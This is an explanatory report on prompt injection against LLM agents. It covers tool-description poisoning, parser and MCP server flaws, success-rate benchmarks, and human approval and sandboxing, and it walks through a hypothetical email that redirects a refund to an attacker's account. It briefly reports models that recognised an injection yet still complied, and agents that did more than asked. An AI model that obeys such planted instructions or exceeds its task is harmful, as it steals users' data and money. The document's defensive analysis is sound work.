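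EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711) was an attack of this kind on Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can draw on a company's internal documents. The security group Aim Labs reported it to Microsoft in January 2025. *Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Exposes Microsoft 365 Copilot Data Without User Interaction* (The Hacker News, 2025) says that an attacker could extract sensitive data from Copilot's context without any action by the user. In an advisory quoted in the article, Microsoft called the flaw "AI command injection" and said it could disclose information over a network. The flaw has a severity score of 9.3, and the article reports no evidence that anyone used it maliciously. The security company Field Effect says that Microsoft fixed it on its own servers in May and that the data at risk included chat histories and documents.

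EchoLeak is somewhat less novel than its discoverers claimed when they presented it as the first of a new class, "LLM Scope Violation". Willison calls it an extended variant of attacks already seen in a dozen products. In all of them, he finds, the system can read private data, takes in text from an attacker, and has some way to send data out. Removing any one of these three conditions would stop the theft. Where output is displayed, developers can remove the third by letting the page load images only from addresses they have approved and by applying similar rules to links.

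EchoLeak shows that output can be dangerous even when it is only displayed. An answer meant for a human reader is also input to a browser, which acts on parts of it. As Xu and colleagues note in the OpenClaw example, a system command does nothing while it sits in a sentence, but they also say that the form of the output determines the threat only "to some degree". Developers cannot display everything as plain text, because users want working links, tables and pictures. Ma and colleagues attribute the difficulty of repairing display flaws to this need to keep legitimate formatting while blocking hostile content.

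### Structured output and its parser

A parser is the code that extracts tool calls from the model's text. Developers rarely write it themselves. It often comes with the server software that runs the model, and it processes the model's output before the application can check it.

vLLM is server software of this kind. In 2025 its parser for Qwen3-Coder, a model for programming tasks, contained the flaw CVE-2025-9141. A parser has to turn the characters "38" into a number when a tool expects an amount, and it normally relies on the type that the developer declared for each argument. When the type was missing or unfamiliar, vLLM's parser passed the argument to Python's eval function. That function can convert the text of a list into a list, but it will also run an expression that does something else entirely. The model only had to write code where an argument belonged.

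According to CIRCL's *GHSA-79j6-g2m3-jgfw*, a copy of the project's advisory, a server was exposed if its operator had enabled tool calling and selected this parser, and if an argument's type was undefined or unrecognised. Version 0.10.0 introduced the flaw and version 0.10.1.1 fixed it. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2014* (2026) rates the flaw's severity at 8.8 and describes the attacker as an authenticated user who gets the model to pass code as an argument. Red Hat's *CVE-2025-9141* states that the attacker needs valid login credentials, so it does not rate the flaw critical.

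That reason holds for someone attacking the server directly, but it is weaker if the server's legitimate user is an application that reads strangers' email. If the refund assistant ran on an affected server and its developers had forgotten to declare a type for the refund's "reason" argument, a customer's email might lead the model to write code in that argument, and the shop's application would supply the valid credentials. The advisories do not describe such an attack, and it would still depend on the model following the email's instructions, but the parser would treat the argument the same way regardless of who had prompted it.

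The attacker's code would also run before the clerk saw the approval dialog, because the flaw acts during the conversion that produces the tool call, and the dialog appears only after the call has been produced. Refusing the refund would therefore not prevent the code from running on the model server.

The check missing from vLLM's parser is easier to specify than the one missing from Langroid. A tool argument should be a value such as a number, text or a list, and never needs to run as code while the server is reading it. A parser that only reads data and can't run functions can build all of these values. Langroid's developers have to allow some expressions and forbid others, because its users want the program to calculate something.

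## Tool results and tool descriptions that redirect the model

In the flaws described so far, the model's output did damage when a program ran it, a database executed it or a browser displayed it. In an agent, the text that misleads the model often arrives through a tool. Each tool result becomes part of the context for the next tool call, so anyone who wrote part of a result can influence what the agent does next.

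The harmful operation may be one that the developers built on purpose. In Ma and colleagues' LiLCVE dataset, seven of the 41 flaws fall in category C3, which covers privileged actions that the model takes through tools. A refund function works correctly when it pays the account named in a well-formed request, so its code contains nothing as conspicuous as a call to eval.

An attacker can plant instructions in a tool's result or description. The attacker can also get the model to pass an unsafe argument to a legitimate tool, or to combine tools that are each harmless alone.

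### One injected email, step by step

Suppose the customer with the broken kettle adds a paragraph below the signature, laid out like a notice from the shop's payment provider. According to the notice, card refunds are failing this week and should go to a holding account with the number listed below. The refund function still takes the destination account from the model.

The clerk asks the assistant to deal with the new messages, the model generates a call to read the inbox, and the application puts the whole email into the context. So far every component has worked as intended. Before the email was added, the model would most likely have looked up order 4417 and refunded the customer's card. Now the context contains two descriptions of how refunds work, one from the shop and one from the customer, and the model may base its next calls on either.

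If the model follows the notice, it still looks up the order and prepares a refund. The amount, order number and reason are correct, but the account is wrong. The approval dialog shows the clerk a £38 refund for a kettle that did arrive broken, and an account number the clerk has no reason to recognise. If the clerk approves, the payment code sends the money to the attacker. The application's log contains the same sequence of calls as a legitimate refund, with one argument changed.

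The notice could also claim that a manager had already approved the change. *NetInjectBench* (Shayoni, Shoaib and colleagues, 2026) tested this kind of claim on agents that manage computer networks. The agents read tickets, alerts and logs, some of which contained fake approvals, emergencies or vendor notices. The paper points out that describing an approval does not create one. A real approval is a record in a separate system that the attacker can't write to. In the shop, the equivalent would be the payment settings, which no customer email can change.

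### Poisoned tool descriptions

The shop might also connect its assistant to an outside MCP server that converts foreign prices into pounds. When the application connects, the server supplies the name and description of its tool, and the application puts both into the context. In tool poisoning, the attacker plants instructions in that description. For example, after a sentence about currencies, the description might state that every refund must name a certain account.

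The model may apply the rule when it fills in a refund request, even if the clerk never asks for a conversion, because the converter's description is in the context during every task. The converter never runs in that case, so a log of its calls would be empty.

Wang, Gao and colleagues (2025) built the first large test of this attack, *MCPTox*. They collected 353 tools from 45 real MCP servers and used LLMs to help write 1,348 test cases, each pairing an ordinary request with a poisoned tool. The model received the poisoned description alongside the server's genuine tools. An attack succeeded if the model generated a call that used a genuine tool for the attacker's purpose. The average success rate across 20 model settings was 36.5%, and the highest was 72.8%, for OpenAI's o1-mini. Claude 3.7 Sonnet refused most often, but in less than 3% of cases.

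The most successful attacks changed an argument in a call that the user wanted, such as the recipient of an email, and worked in 46.7% of cases on average. The rate was 36.7% for attacks in which the user asked for the poisoned tool's own function and the description diverted the model to a different tool. It was 26.7% for attacks in which the description made the model add an extra action to a related request, such as any file operation. Wang and colleagues suggest that a changed argument is harder to notice because the call itself is still the one the user intended. The attack on the kettle refund also changes an argument in a call the user wanted, although its instruction arrives by email.

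Malicious instructions that work in a tool's result may not work in its description. MCPTox took attacks from InjecAgent, an older benchmark that plants instructions in tool results, and moved them into tool descriptions. Against one small model, Qwen3-8b with its reasoning mode on, these attacks succeeded 0.1% of the time, while attacks written for descriptions succeeded 41.8% of the time. The paper's explanation is that a result is the newest text in the context, whereas a description is one of many that have been there from the start. A command in a description needs to state when it applies. Developers can't assume that a model that resists instructions injected into emails will also resist poisoned tool descriptions.

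MCPTox checked only which calls the models generated, whereas Shaikh and Montaruli (2026) ran the tools in *MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks*. They tested 18 models, each in 11 agent frameworks and through OpenAI's interface directly, and tried 45 attack scenarios on each combination. The agents had access to a folder containing a planted secret, and a test server stood in for the attacker's. Of the 9,215 runs that produced a verdict, the attack succeeded in 2,113, or 22.9%.

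The secret verifiably reached the test server in 255 runs, or 2.8% of the total. In most of the other successful runs, the agent made a call the attacker wanted, but no data verifiably left. The 2.8% is a low estimate of theft because in 1,067 runs the call went to a tool on the malicious server, which only recorded it, and a real attacker would have kept whatever the call contained.

The frameworks did little by design to stop the attacks. None of them checked the content of tool descriptions, and nine of the 12 configurations had attack success rates between 23.4% and 26.1%. Pydantic AI's rate was lower, at 16.6%, because it rejects two tools with the same name, which happened to block 14 of the scenarios. AG2's rate was only 4.6% because it rarely completed the outgoing call, even after the model had issued it.

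Shaikh and Montaruli sent five reports of their findings to four organisations, which rejected all five. The maintainers of the MCP development kit answered that the application should review tool calls. LangChain's maintainers answered that their library is supposed to pass on tool descriptions unchanged. Microsoft, replying about its AutoGen framework, pointed out that its documentation describes MCP servers as trusted.

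Microsoft's argument is convincing for a server that the user installs and runs locally. A malicious local server can already read the user's files, so its author has little need to mislead a model. The argument is much weaker for a remote server. The operator of a remote currency converter has no access to the shop's orders or payments, but a poisoned description might provide that access. Despite the MCP standard's warning about untrusted annotations, the scenario that used such annotations succeeded in 24.3% of runs.

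### Unsafe arguments to a legitimate tool

Tool poisoning involves a malicious server, but an attacker can also exploit a legitimate server with an accurate description if one of its tools accepts an argument that it should reject. The attacker only has to get the model to supply that argument.

The server mcp-markdownify-server converts PDFs, images, web pages and other material into Markdown. Its get-markdown-file tool is meant to return Markdown files. According to OSV's *CVE-2025-5273* (2025), versions before 1.0.0 let an attacker write a prompt that, once the application read it, caused the tool to read any file on the computer running the server. If the shop used this server for customers' attachments, an attacker could send an email requesting a file of passwords and claiming it was the customer's receipt. The model would put the file's location in an ordinary tool call, and the server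 would return the contents.

Public records disagree about the status and severity of this flaw. Snyk, the security company whose researcher found it, reported in May 2025 that the developers had written a fix but not released it (*Files or Directories Accessible to External Parties Affecting mcp-markdownify-server package*, 2025). INCIBE's *CVE-2025-5273* (2025) still lists all versions as vulnerable, although version 1.0.0 is outside the affected range. INCIBE gives the flaw a base severity score of 8.2, while OSV's score of 6.9 includes an adjustment for exploits known only as proofs of concept.

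A second tool on the same server, which converts web pages, had a similar flaw, CVE-2025-5276, that let an attacker get the model to request an address on the server's internal network. *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions* (Shi, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the repair. The developers restricted the tool to ordinary web addresses and blocked private ones, but a user later pointed out that the check could be bypassed through weaknesses inherited from another project.

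Flaws of this type are common in MCP servers. Shi and colleagues collected 53 vulnerabilities in 45 servers and found that 81% were "taint-style", meaning that untrusted input reached a sensitive operation. They also examined the descriptions of 1,856 tools from 100 popular servers and found that about 65% covered only what the tool does, while 7% included a security restriction. A model that reads "convert a webpage to markdown" has no information about which addresses are off limits. A better description would only influence which argument the model chooses, whereas the tool's code can reject a bad argument.

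### Harmless tools in a harmful sequence

A sequence of tool calls can cause harm even when no tool has a flaw and every argument is valid. Suppose the shop's assistant needs to look up orders and reply to customers. An injected email could lead the model to look up someone else's order and then put the address in a reply to the attacker, using only the kinds of calls that the assistant makes many times a day.

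The Shaikh and Montaruli experiment included such sequences. Its honest server offered five tools, including one that read files and one that sent data to a web address. A planted instruction asked the agent to read the file containing the secret and then send it. Only the honest server's two web tools could contact the test server, so in all 742 runs where a request arrived there, the agent had used a legitimate tool for the attacker's purpose.

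Permissions granted tool by tool do not prevent this. The reply to the attacker is harmful because it contains another customer's address, and the send function has no information about where the text of its message came from. The application would have to track that, or keep the address and the attacker's email in separate sessions. In the talk reported by Infosecurity Magazine, Ariel Fogel said that lists of approved commands had even made some attacks easier, because the commands the attacker needed were already on the list.

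### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

Simon Willison calls the three conditions he found behind EchoLeak (private data, untrusted content and an outward channel) the "lethal trifecta". Checking for them can also reveal dangerous combinations in advance. The refund assistant meets all three once it can send replies, because the order database holds private data, the inbox holds text from strangers, and replies go to whoever wrote in.

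Meta derived a design rule from this called the Rule of Two. As Fogel describes it, an agent should have at most two of the three properties in any session that does not require human approval. Meta's October 2025 text defines the third property more broadly than Willison does, as the ability to "change state or communicate externally", so it covers paying a refund or deleting an order as well as sending a message. The rule applies to whole sessions because text the agent has read stays in its context. If the assistant reads a hostile email, later looks up an order and then sends a message, no single step involves all three properties, but the session does. The shop could comply by handling mail in sessions that can neither send messages nor change anything, or by having a clerk approve every outgoing message and every refund.

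Fogel called both ideas helpful for limiting damage but warned that they are not a complete defence, since researchers had already shown attacks that work with only two of the properties. The magazine does not identify that research, but the trifecta describes how data is stolen, and an email could cause other kinds of harm. It could redirect a payment if the assistant could pay refunds, even without access to private data. If the assistant could read orders and email but had no outward channel, an email could still make it tell the clerk that a faulty product had already been replaced.

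Developers can also misjudge which properties an agent has. A shop might stop its assistant from reading email and conclude that all its remaining sources are trusted, even though the order records contain delivery notes typed by customers. The assistant would still have all three properties, although an attack through such a note would appear to need only two.

Meta's rule covers the refund assistant even if the assistant cannot send messages, because the rule's third property includes changes of state. The assistant reads strangers' email, looks up private orders and pays out money, so a person has to approve what it does. Many of the tasks companies want agents to do combine the same three properties, and for those tasks the rule requires either more human approvals or agents that can do less.

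### How often models follow injected instructions

Attack success rates measured in 2026 range from 0% to 100%. The highest come from small open models with no added defences. Zhu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agent is More Brittle Than You Think*, tested nine of these models on the banking tasks in AgentDojo, a simulated environment in which tool results contain injected instructions. They combined 16 user tasks with nine attacker goals and four styles of attack, for 576 scenarios per model. When an attack succeeded, the agent nearly always complied immediately. Each model voiced an objection in fewer than 9% of the successful attacks against it.

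The lowest rates are for recent models from Anthropic, which publishes its own test results in reports called system cards. Anthropic says in its July 2026 card for Claude Opus 5 that resistance to prompt injection improved more over Opus 4.8 than any other part of its agent safety tests. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* gives figures from that card, some of them from a test by the security company Gray Swan. VentureBeat gives figures from the February 2026 card for Claude Opus 4.6, broken down by task and number of attempts.

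| Model | Test | Attempts | Attack success rate | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nine open models, 4 to 32 billion parameters | AgentDojo banking tasks | 576 scenarios per model | 82% to 100% | Zhu and colleagues |
| Three open models, 7 to 8 billion parameters | Network operations | 240 in total | 82.5% | Shayoni and colleagues |
| Amazon Nova Pro | MCP tool poisoning | 493 valid runs | 49.7% | Shaikh and Montaruli |
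| GPT-5.5 | MCP tool poisoning | 354 valid runs | 12.4% | Shaikh and Montaruli |
| Claude Fable 5 | MCP tool poisoning | 465 valid runs | 0.4% | Shaikh and Montaruli |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Programming | 200 | 0% | VentureBeat |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Operating a graphical interface, no safeguards | 1 | 17.8% | VentureBeat |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | The same | 200 | 78.6% | VentureBeat |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | The same, with safeguards | 200 | 57.1% | VentureBeat |
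| Claude Opus 4.8 | Gray Swan | 15 | 5.5% | The Decoder |
| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan | 15 | 2.0% | The Decoder |
| Claude Opus 5 | Browser use | 129 scenarios | 0% | The Decoder |

The tests differ too much to rank all these models on one scale. For Opus 4.6 alone, the attack success rate ranges from 0% to 78.6%, depending on the task and how many attempts the attacker gets. A customer who writes to the shop can send many emails, so the success rate for a single attempt understates the risk.

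The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that in an earlier Gray Swan test, a single strong attack succeeded 4.7% of the time against that model. At least one attack succeeded in 33.6% of cases after ten attempts and 63% after a hundred. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, those rates would have been 38% and 99%. Some targets evidently resisted far more attempts than others, so an average success rate hides large differences between situations.

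Attack success rates can also have different denominators. Anthropic reports that attacks on Opus 4.5 in a browser succeeded 8.0% of the time against the model alone and 1.4% with improved safeguards. The automated attacker adapted its attacks and had 100 attempts in each environment, but the percentages are shares of all the attacks the model encountered. The share of environments in which at least one attack succeeded could be much higher, and it matters more to a shop because one successful email is enough to lose a payment.

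No attack succeeded against Opus 5 in the browser, which is a strong result, but the test covered only 129 scenarios. Even if those were a random sample of attacks, that result would be consistent with a true success rate of about 2%. Real attackers also look for whatever works rather than choosing attacks at random. Gavish (2026), in *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, writes that the problem requires ongoing work because the agents and the content they read keep changing.

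Newer models are not always safer. MCPTox (2025) found that more capable models were often easier to attack because they followed instructions better, including the attacker's. A year later, Shaikh and Montaruli found the opposite among Anthropic's models. Fable 5, Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5 all had rates below 2%, while the older Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 had rates of 12.5% and 14.5%. Among Mistral's models, the rate rose from 21.6% for Mistral Large 2 to 43.7% for Mistral Large 3. Differences in safety training are the most likely reason, but some models may also have seen similar scenarios in training, because the scenarios came from published attacks.

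Better models also help less against some attacks than others. *WebMCP Tool Surface Poisoning* (2026) tested agents that use tools offered by web pages, comparing GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet with the newer GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. When attacks relied on the wording of a tool's description, the newer models called the malicious tool less often on average in three of five conditions and equally often in the other two. In the two conditions that exploited weaknesses in the protocol, the newer models still called it 94% and 100% of the time.

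Developers also cannot rely on a model's own warnings. Claude Sonnet 5 failed in only ten of the Shaikh and Montaruli runs, but in four of those it identified the text as a prompt injection and still made the tool call the attacker wanted.

### Injections found on the public web

Laboratory tests measure the effects of attacks, but not how often attacks occur in practice. In April 2026, Google published the results of a search for prompt injections in Common Crawl, a public archive that stores two to three billion web pages a month. Google first searched for typical phrases, such as requests to ignore earlier instructions. It then used its Gemini model to classify whether each passage belonged on its page, and people checked the results. The phrase search alone would have been misleading, because most of the matches were articles and papers about prompt injection.

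Many of the remaining instructions served purposes other than theft. Some site owners hid jokes that changed an assistant's tone, and others asked it to add useful context to its summaries. Businesses tried to get assistants to recommend them over their competitors. Some sites told AI agents to stay away, and one tried to lure them to a page that never finished loading. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) similarly lists site owners and contributors, as well as adversaries, among the people who can embed instructions in web pages.

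Google found a small number of injections that aimed to steal data and several that tried to delete the files on a user's computer. Most looked like experiments or pranks by individual site owners, and Google saw little use of the more advanced methods researchers published in 2025. Malicious cases increased by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, but Google doesn't report how many pages were malicious, so the increase could reflect a modest number of sites.

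The security company Forcepoint also searched for injections. According to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*, neither company found sophisticated, coordinated campaigns. But Forcepoint saw the same templates on several domains and took this as a sign of organised tools. Some injections were in HTML comments or page metadata, where readers would not see them.

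These searches cover only part of the problem. Common Crawl leaves out private email, most social media and anything behind a login, and a search for known phrases misses new ones. An attacker who wants a refund from one shop has no reason to publish the instruction on a website, so a message like the one about the kettle would not appear in either study.

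## Approval and review by people

Meta's Rule of Two relies on human approval for the riskiest sessions. Approval helps only if the reviewer sees what the agent is about to do, understands it and is willing to refuse, and if the program then carries out only the approved action.

### How an approval step can fail

An approval dialog may misdescribe the action a person is approving, because the agent itself often writes the dialog's text. Researchers showed in 2025 and 2026 that this could happen in several coding agents.

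Even when the description is accurate, a different action may run after approval. Kumar (2026), in *Loopjacking*, reproduced this failure in released agent products and found that showing the complete action, then comparing it with the action about to run, blocked the tested cases. Better judgement at the time of approval would not help because, as *Approval Laundering* (2026) points out, the program can send the tool something else even after a correct decision.

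A reviewer can also see the actual action without understanding what it will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of a request for approval to run a setup script. The command looks routine, but approving it authorizes whatever code the script contains.

People who see frequent approval prompts can get into the habit of accepting them, a problem known as approval fatigue. Software practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) said they became less careful over time, clicking through familiar prompts and sometimes skipping the review when they were in a hurry. Approval fatigue is related to automation bias, the tendency to trust an automated system's output and check it too little.

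These failures need different repairs, because an accurate dialog doesn't help people who have stopped reading it, and reading it carefully doesn't prevent a change made after they approve.

### Consent Integrity

Weng (2026), in *What You Approve Is What Executes*, deals with the mismatch between the approved action and the executed one. Weng calls the missing property Consent Integrity and defines it by four conditions, which must hold for every action with real consequences:

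1. A trusted program outside the agent, the mediator, writes the description from the action itself and ignores the agent's account of it.
2. The description includes the facts that matter for security, even if the command is disguised. These include where data is going, whether downloaded code will run, and whether the action reads passwords, deletes something permanently, gains extra privileges or writes outside the working folder.
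3. The dialog appears, and the person answers it, through a channel that the agent can't draw over or answer itself.
4. The approval is valid only for the exact action that the person saw.

The idea comes from digital signatures and banking. A hardware wallet, for example, is a small device with its own screen on which people approve cryptocurrency payments. Malware on the owner's computer may alter a payment, but the wallet displays the real details straight from its secure chip, so the owner doesn't have to trust the computer. Specialists call the corresponding requirement for signatures "What You See Is What You Sign".

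Weng points out two ways in which agents are harder to handle than wallets. First, an attacker may have misled the component that explains the action to the person, so the explanation has to come from somewhere else. Second, a payment is easy to read once the device has decoded it, but an agent's action may be a shell command (a line of text that the operating system executes) whose effect depends on other programs and files. In this respect a refund, with its amount and account number, is closer to a wallet payment than to a shell command. Consent Integrity should therefore be easier to achieve for agents with a few narrow tools than for coding agents, although Weng tested only commands.

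No program can work out the effect of every command, so Weng also defines a weaker guarantee, relative to whatever analyser the mediator uses. The mediator must show every security-relevant fact that the analyser can reliably extract. If the analyser can't classify something, the mediator must mark it as uninspectable or high-risk. The guarantee is meant to prevent a "silent approval bypass", in which a dangerous action runs although the mediator neither named the danger nor flagged the action. A system that meets the guarantee may often have to report that it can't explain a command, but it never presents a dangerous command as safe. The guarantee doesn't ensure that the reviewer understands the dialog.

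### What Weng built and what Weng assumed

The prototype is about 500 lines of Python and contains the analyser, the code that writes the descriptions, and the check that ties an approval to one action. The analyser undoes common encodings and opens local scripts that a command would run. It also tracks where files came from, so running a file the agent downloaded earlier counts as running code from the network. After an approval, the mediator computes a fingerprint of the approved action and refuses any action with a different fingerprint.

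Weng assumed two things that the system doesn't enforce: every consequential action passes through the mediator, and the agent can't interfere with the dialog. A real product would have to enforce the first with the operating system, because an agent with another way to run a command could avoid both the description and the fingerprint check. The tests therefore cover the quality of the analysis, and they use a simulated attacker instead of a commercial agent.

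Of Weng's 22 harmful test cases, the prototype explained 17 and flagged the other five. It also refused all three attempts to swap an action after approval. Weng warns against relying on these results, since the same person wrote the analyser and the cases. An earlier version had also scored perfectly on its own test set even though it let through common abuses of trusted tools.

### What the tests mean for 100 commands

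Tests on two independent catalogues gave more realistic results. GTFOBins lists ways to abuse ordinary Unix programs, and Weng turned its entries into 1,330 commands. The prototype flagged 90.0% of them and let the rest pass silently. The other catalogue, tldr-pages, contains examples of normal use. Of its 28,798 commands, 95.9% triggered a prompt, and the prototype marked 87.0% as uninspectable.

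| Out of 100 commands | Catalogued abuses | Normal commands |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt that names a danger | about 30 | about 9 |
| Prompt that says the command is uninspectable | about 60 | 87 |
| No prompt | 10 | about 4 |

The prototype prompted slightly more often for normal commands than for abuses, so a reviewer learns almost nothing from seeing a prompt. Prompts that name a danger are more informative because they are about three times as common for abuses as for normal commands. But if 10 of every 10,000 commands were abuses, the reviewer would see about 9,600 prompts at these rates. Only nine would concern an abuse, and few people would still be reading carefully when one of them appeared.

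Both problems come from the prototype's list of trusted tools. Every silent pass involved a tool on the list, and 83.4% of the normal commands were uninspectable because their tool was missing from it. A longer list would reduce the number of prompts but give an attacker more tools to abuse. Better analysis can ease this trade-off somewhat. Weng reduced silent passes from 15.0% to 10.0% by adding a check for writes outside the working folder and widening two other checks, but doesn't expect the trade-off to disappear for a mediator that only examines commands before they run.

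The figures probably overstate both problems for everyday use. Of the 133 silent passes, 85 wrote only to temporary folders, eight were harmless by themselves, and 21 were real gaps in the analysis. The remaining 19 wrote to files in the working folder, which would be dangerous only if something used those files later. The catalogue of normal commands covers 6,503 tools, but most developers use a small number of tools repeatedly, so a trust list of those few would spare them many prompts. Prompts are also warranted for some normal commands, such as those that delete files.

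### What reviewers notice

There is limited evidence on whether people would read and understand an approval dialog, even if it were accurate. Most controlled studies of people supervising agents date from 2026 and use simulated tasks.

In *Are You Sure?*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) had 303 people do tasks such as choosing a job candidate, preparing a medical report or answering email, using an agent that the researchers had compromised. Afterwards, the researchers asked whether anything had seemed unusual. Among participants who had seen only a warning at the start, 8.6% said yes or were unsure. The share was 20.0% among those who saw a reminder beside every reply, and 25.0% among those whose work was interrupted by an alert when the output looked suspicious. Before the tasks, about three quarters of the participants were confident they could spot problems with AI.

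Interrupting people seems to help, but three quarters of those interrupted still remained unaware. The size of the improvement is uncertain because the paper gives group sizes of 101, 103 and 99 when describing the method but 183, 60 and 60 in the results. The participants also weren't approving individual actions, so the study shows how rarely people notice a misled agent while concentrating on a task, but is weaker evidence about approval dialogs.

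*Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) compared people completing online tasks themselves with the same people overseeing Operator, an agent that uses websites. In the oversight condition, participants watched recordings of Operator, letting them play if they approved and skipping ahead if they disagreed. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, report that oversight helped people avoid manipulative interfaces but also narrowed their attention and demanded more mental effort. They also cite an experiment in which an interface helped people find errors in an agent's work faster but gave them more false confidence.

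There is even less evidence about people reviewing AI-written code. In one of Li and colleagues' scenarios, an agent recommended a malicious software package to someone writing a new function. None of the IT professionals and 8.1% of the other participants noticed anything odd. In a scenario about judging code quality, 9.1% of the IT professionals and 13.5% of the others did. The researchers suggest that experts concentrate on the quality of the output and forget to ask whether the agent is trustworthy. So few people noticed in either group that the gap between them could easily be chance, but the results don't support the idea that technical knowledge protects reviewers. Neither scenario measured how often reviewers find security flaws in a finished code change.

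### How often developers approve

Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, approve 97% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). An earlier Anthropic article, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, put the share at 93%. These rates don't prove that users are careless, since nearly all of the requests may have been harmless. But the same users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents before it starts work. The approval and rejection rates aren't directly comparable, because users may reject a plan for being poor rather than dangerous. Still, the difference suggests that people engage more with a decision about the whole task.

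An experiment in the same 2026 article is better evidence. Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew someone was evaluating them but not what for. Only 143, or 13.6%, refused the command. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

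This result is consistent with approval fatigue, but the testers weren't working on their own projects and may have cared less about the damage than a developer would. Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the result, because the article announces a replacement for manual approval.

Many developers have stopped answering approval prompts. By June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that lets certain shell commands run without a prompt, and Anthropic considers many of these rules practically equivalent to allowing any command. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* found the same behaviour among 290 reports about agents working with files. User review contributed to the problem in 105 of them. In 80, the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31, the prompt had given the user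 too little information to judge the action.

### Giving the reviewer better information

Hossain and colleagues tested whether a better dialog leads to better decisions about actions that look harmless on their own. In their example, a user asks an agent to send an auditor only the totals from a set of invoices. An injected instruction makes the agent copy the individual invoice rows into the report, and the agent then asks permission to send the report to the auditor. The tool and the recipient are both allowed, so the reviewer can recognise the violation only by knowing what went into the report.

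Eighty volunteers each judged 12 requests, half of them unsafe, using one of four dialogs. The first gave only a short description. The second added the exact arguments of the tool call. The third also showed the user's original restrictions and a log of everything the agent had done. The fourth contained the same facts as the log, but linked the relevant events and stated their combined effect, for example that an attachment was built from raw invoice rows.

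| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| Exact arguments | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Restrictions and full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts with the combined effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. The further gain from organising it is uncertain, because only 20 people used each dialog. After statistical adjustment, organising the information reduced unsafe approvals by an estimated 7.9 percentage points, but the data are compatible with anything from a 19.7-point reduction to a 3.8-point increase. When a violation depended on a connection across several steps, people gave seven unsafe approvals out of 30 with the log and the same number with the organised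 version.

Better decisions also took longer. At the median times, 100 approvals would take about 27 minutes with the short description and 55 minutes with the most informative dialog. Someone who answers that many prompts a day is likely to start skimming, but the study was too short to show this effect.

Reviewers with the short description still refused 45% of the unsafe requests, far more than the 13.6% in Anthropic's experiment. The settings probably explain much of the difference. The volunteers were only reviewing, and half the requests they saw were unsafe, whereas the testers were busy with a programming task and saw one dangerous command among many harmless ones. Real approvals are closer to the testers' situation, so the volunteer study probably overstates how often people refuse unsafe requests in practice.

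The volunteers also received summaries that were always correct. When Hossain and colleagues tested the software that would produce such summaries, it detected 107 of 120 violations, reported that evidence was missing for six and missed seven. A reviewer who had learned to trust the summaries might approve those seven with more confidence than before. The researchers recommend linking each statement in a summary to the events behind it, and propose a further study with deliberately wrong summaries.

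### Asking about fewer actions

A system could instead ask for approval only before risky actions. Weng's mediator does this in principle, since it prompts the user only when it finds a danger or can't inspect the command. Deciding in advance which actions count as risky is difficult.

Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested whether users could set an agent's permissions themselves. The 113 participants, none with a professional software background, supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven actions went beyond the assigned task, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass. One group reviewed every action. For another, a model let eight actions run and sent the other ten to the participant for approval. The last group set rules beforehand, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never"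 for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private data.

The rules reduced the average number of prompts from 18 to 10.9 but gave weaker protection. People asked to approve every action blocked 59.6% of the excess actions, compared with 53.9% for the group with the model and 39.6% for the group with rules. The difference between rules and approving every action remained statistically significant after correction, but the difference between rules and the model did not.

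The 35 participants who wrote rules mostly postponed the decision, choosing "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules. When asked, they approved 66.8% of the excess actions, compared with 40.3% among participants who reviewed every action. Only 10 of the 35 chose "never" for reading private data. That rule would not have interfered with the assigned task, which never required private data, but participants couldn't know this when they wrote their rules. Participants in all three groups felt similarly in control, so users' confidence is a poor guide to how well a permission system protects them.

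Yan's numbers don't show why people with rules approved more, but writing a rule may have made them feel they had already dealt with the risk. Approving an excess action wasn't always a mistake. When the system asked 31 rule-writers about phoning the airport to confirm a flight, all of them said yes, and some users would be grateful for the call.

In the group with the model, the model sent all seven excess actions to the participants for approval, but the participants approved 46.1% of these requests. Any system that leaves the last decision to a person can therefore allow excess actions even when it flags all of them. For the most serious actions, always refusing may protect people better than asking a well-chosen question.

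### Sandboxing

Another way to reduce approval prompts is to run the agent in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits which files and network addresses it can reach. Fewer actions then need approval, because the agent can do less damage. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a survey of deployed agents, describes such an option in Claude Code. It restricts commands' access to files and the network, and the agent can write only to the folder where it started and its subfolders.

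Anthropic calls sandboxing safe but laborious, because somebody has to configure each new capability and anything that needs the network or the host computer breaks the isolation. A sandbox also can't distinguish wanted from unwanted changes inside the permitted folder. Practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* had seen agents stay within every permission boundary and still do more than they were asked.

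### Letting a model approve

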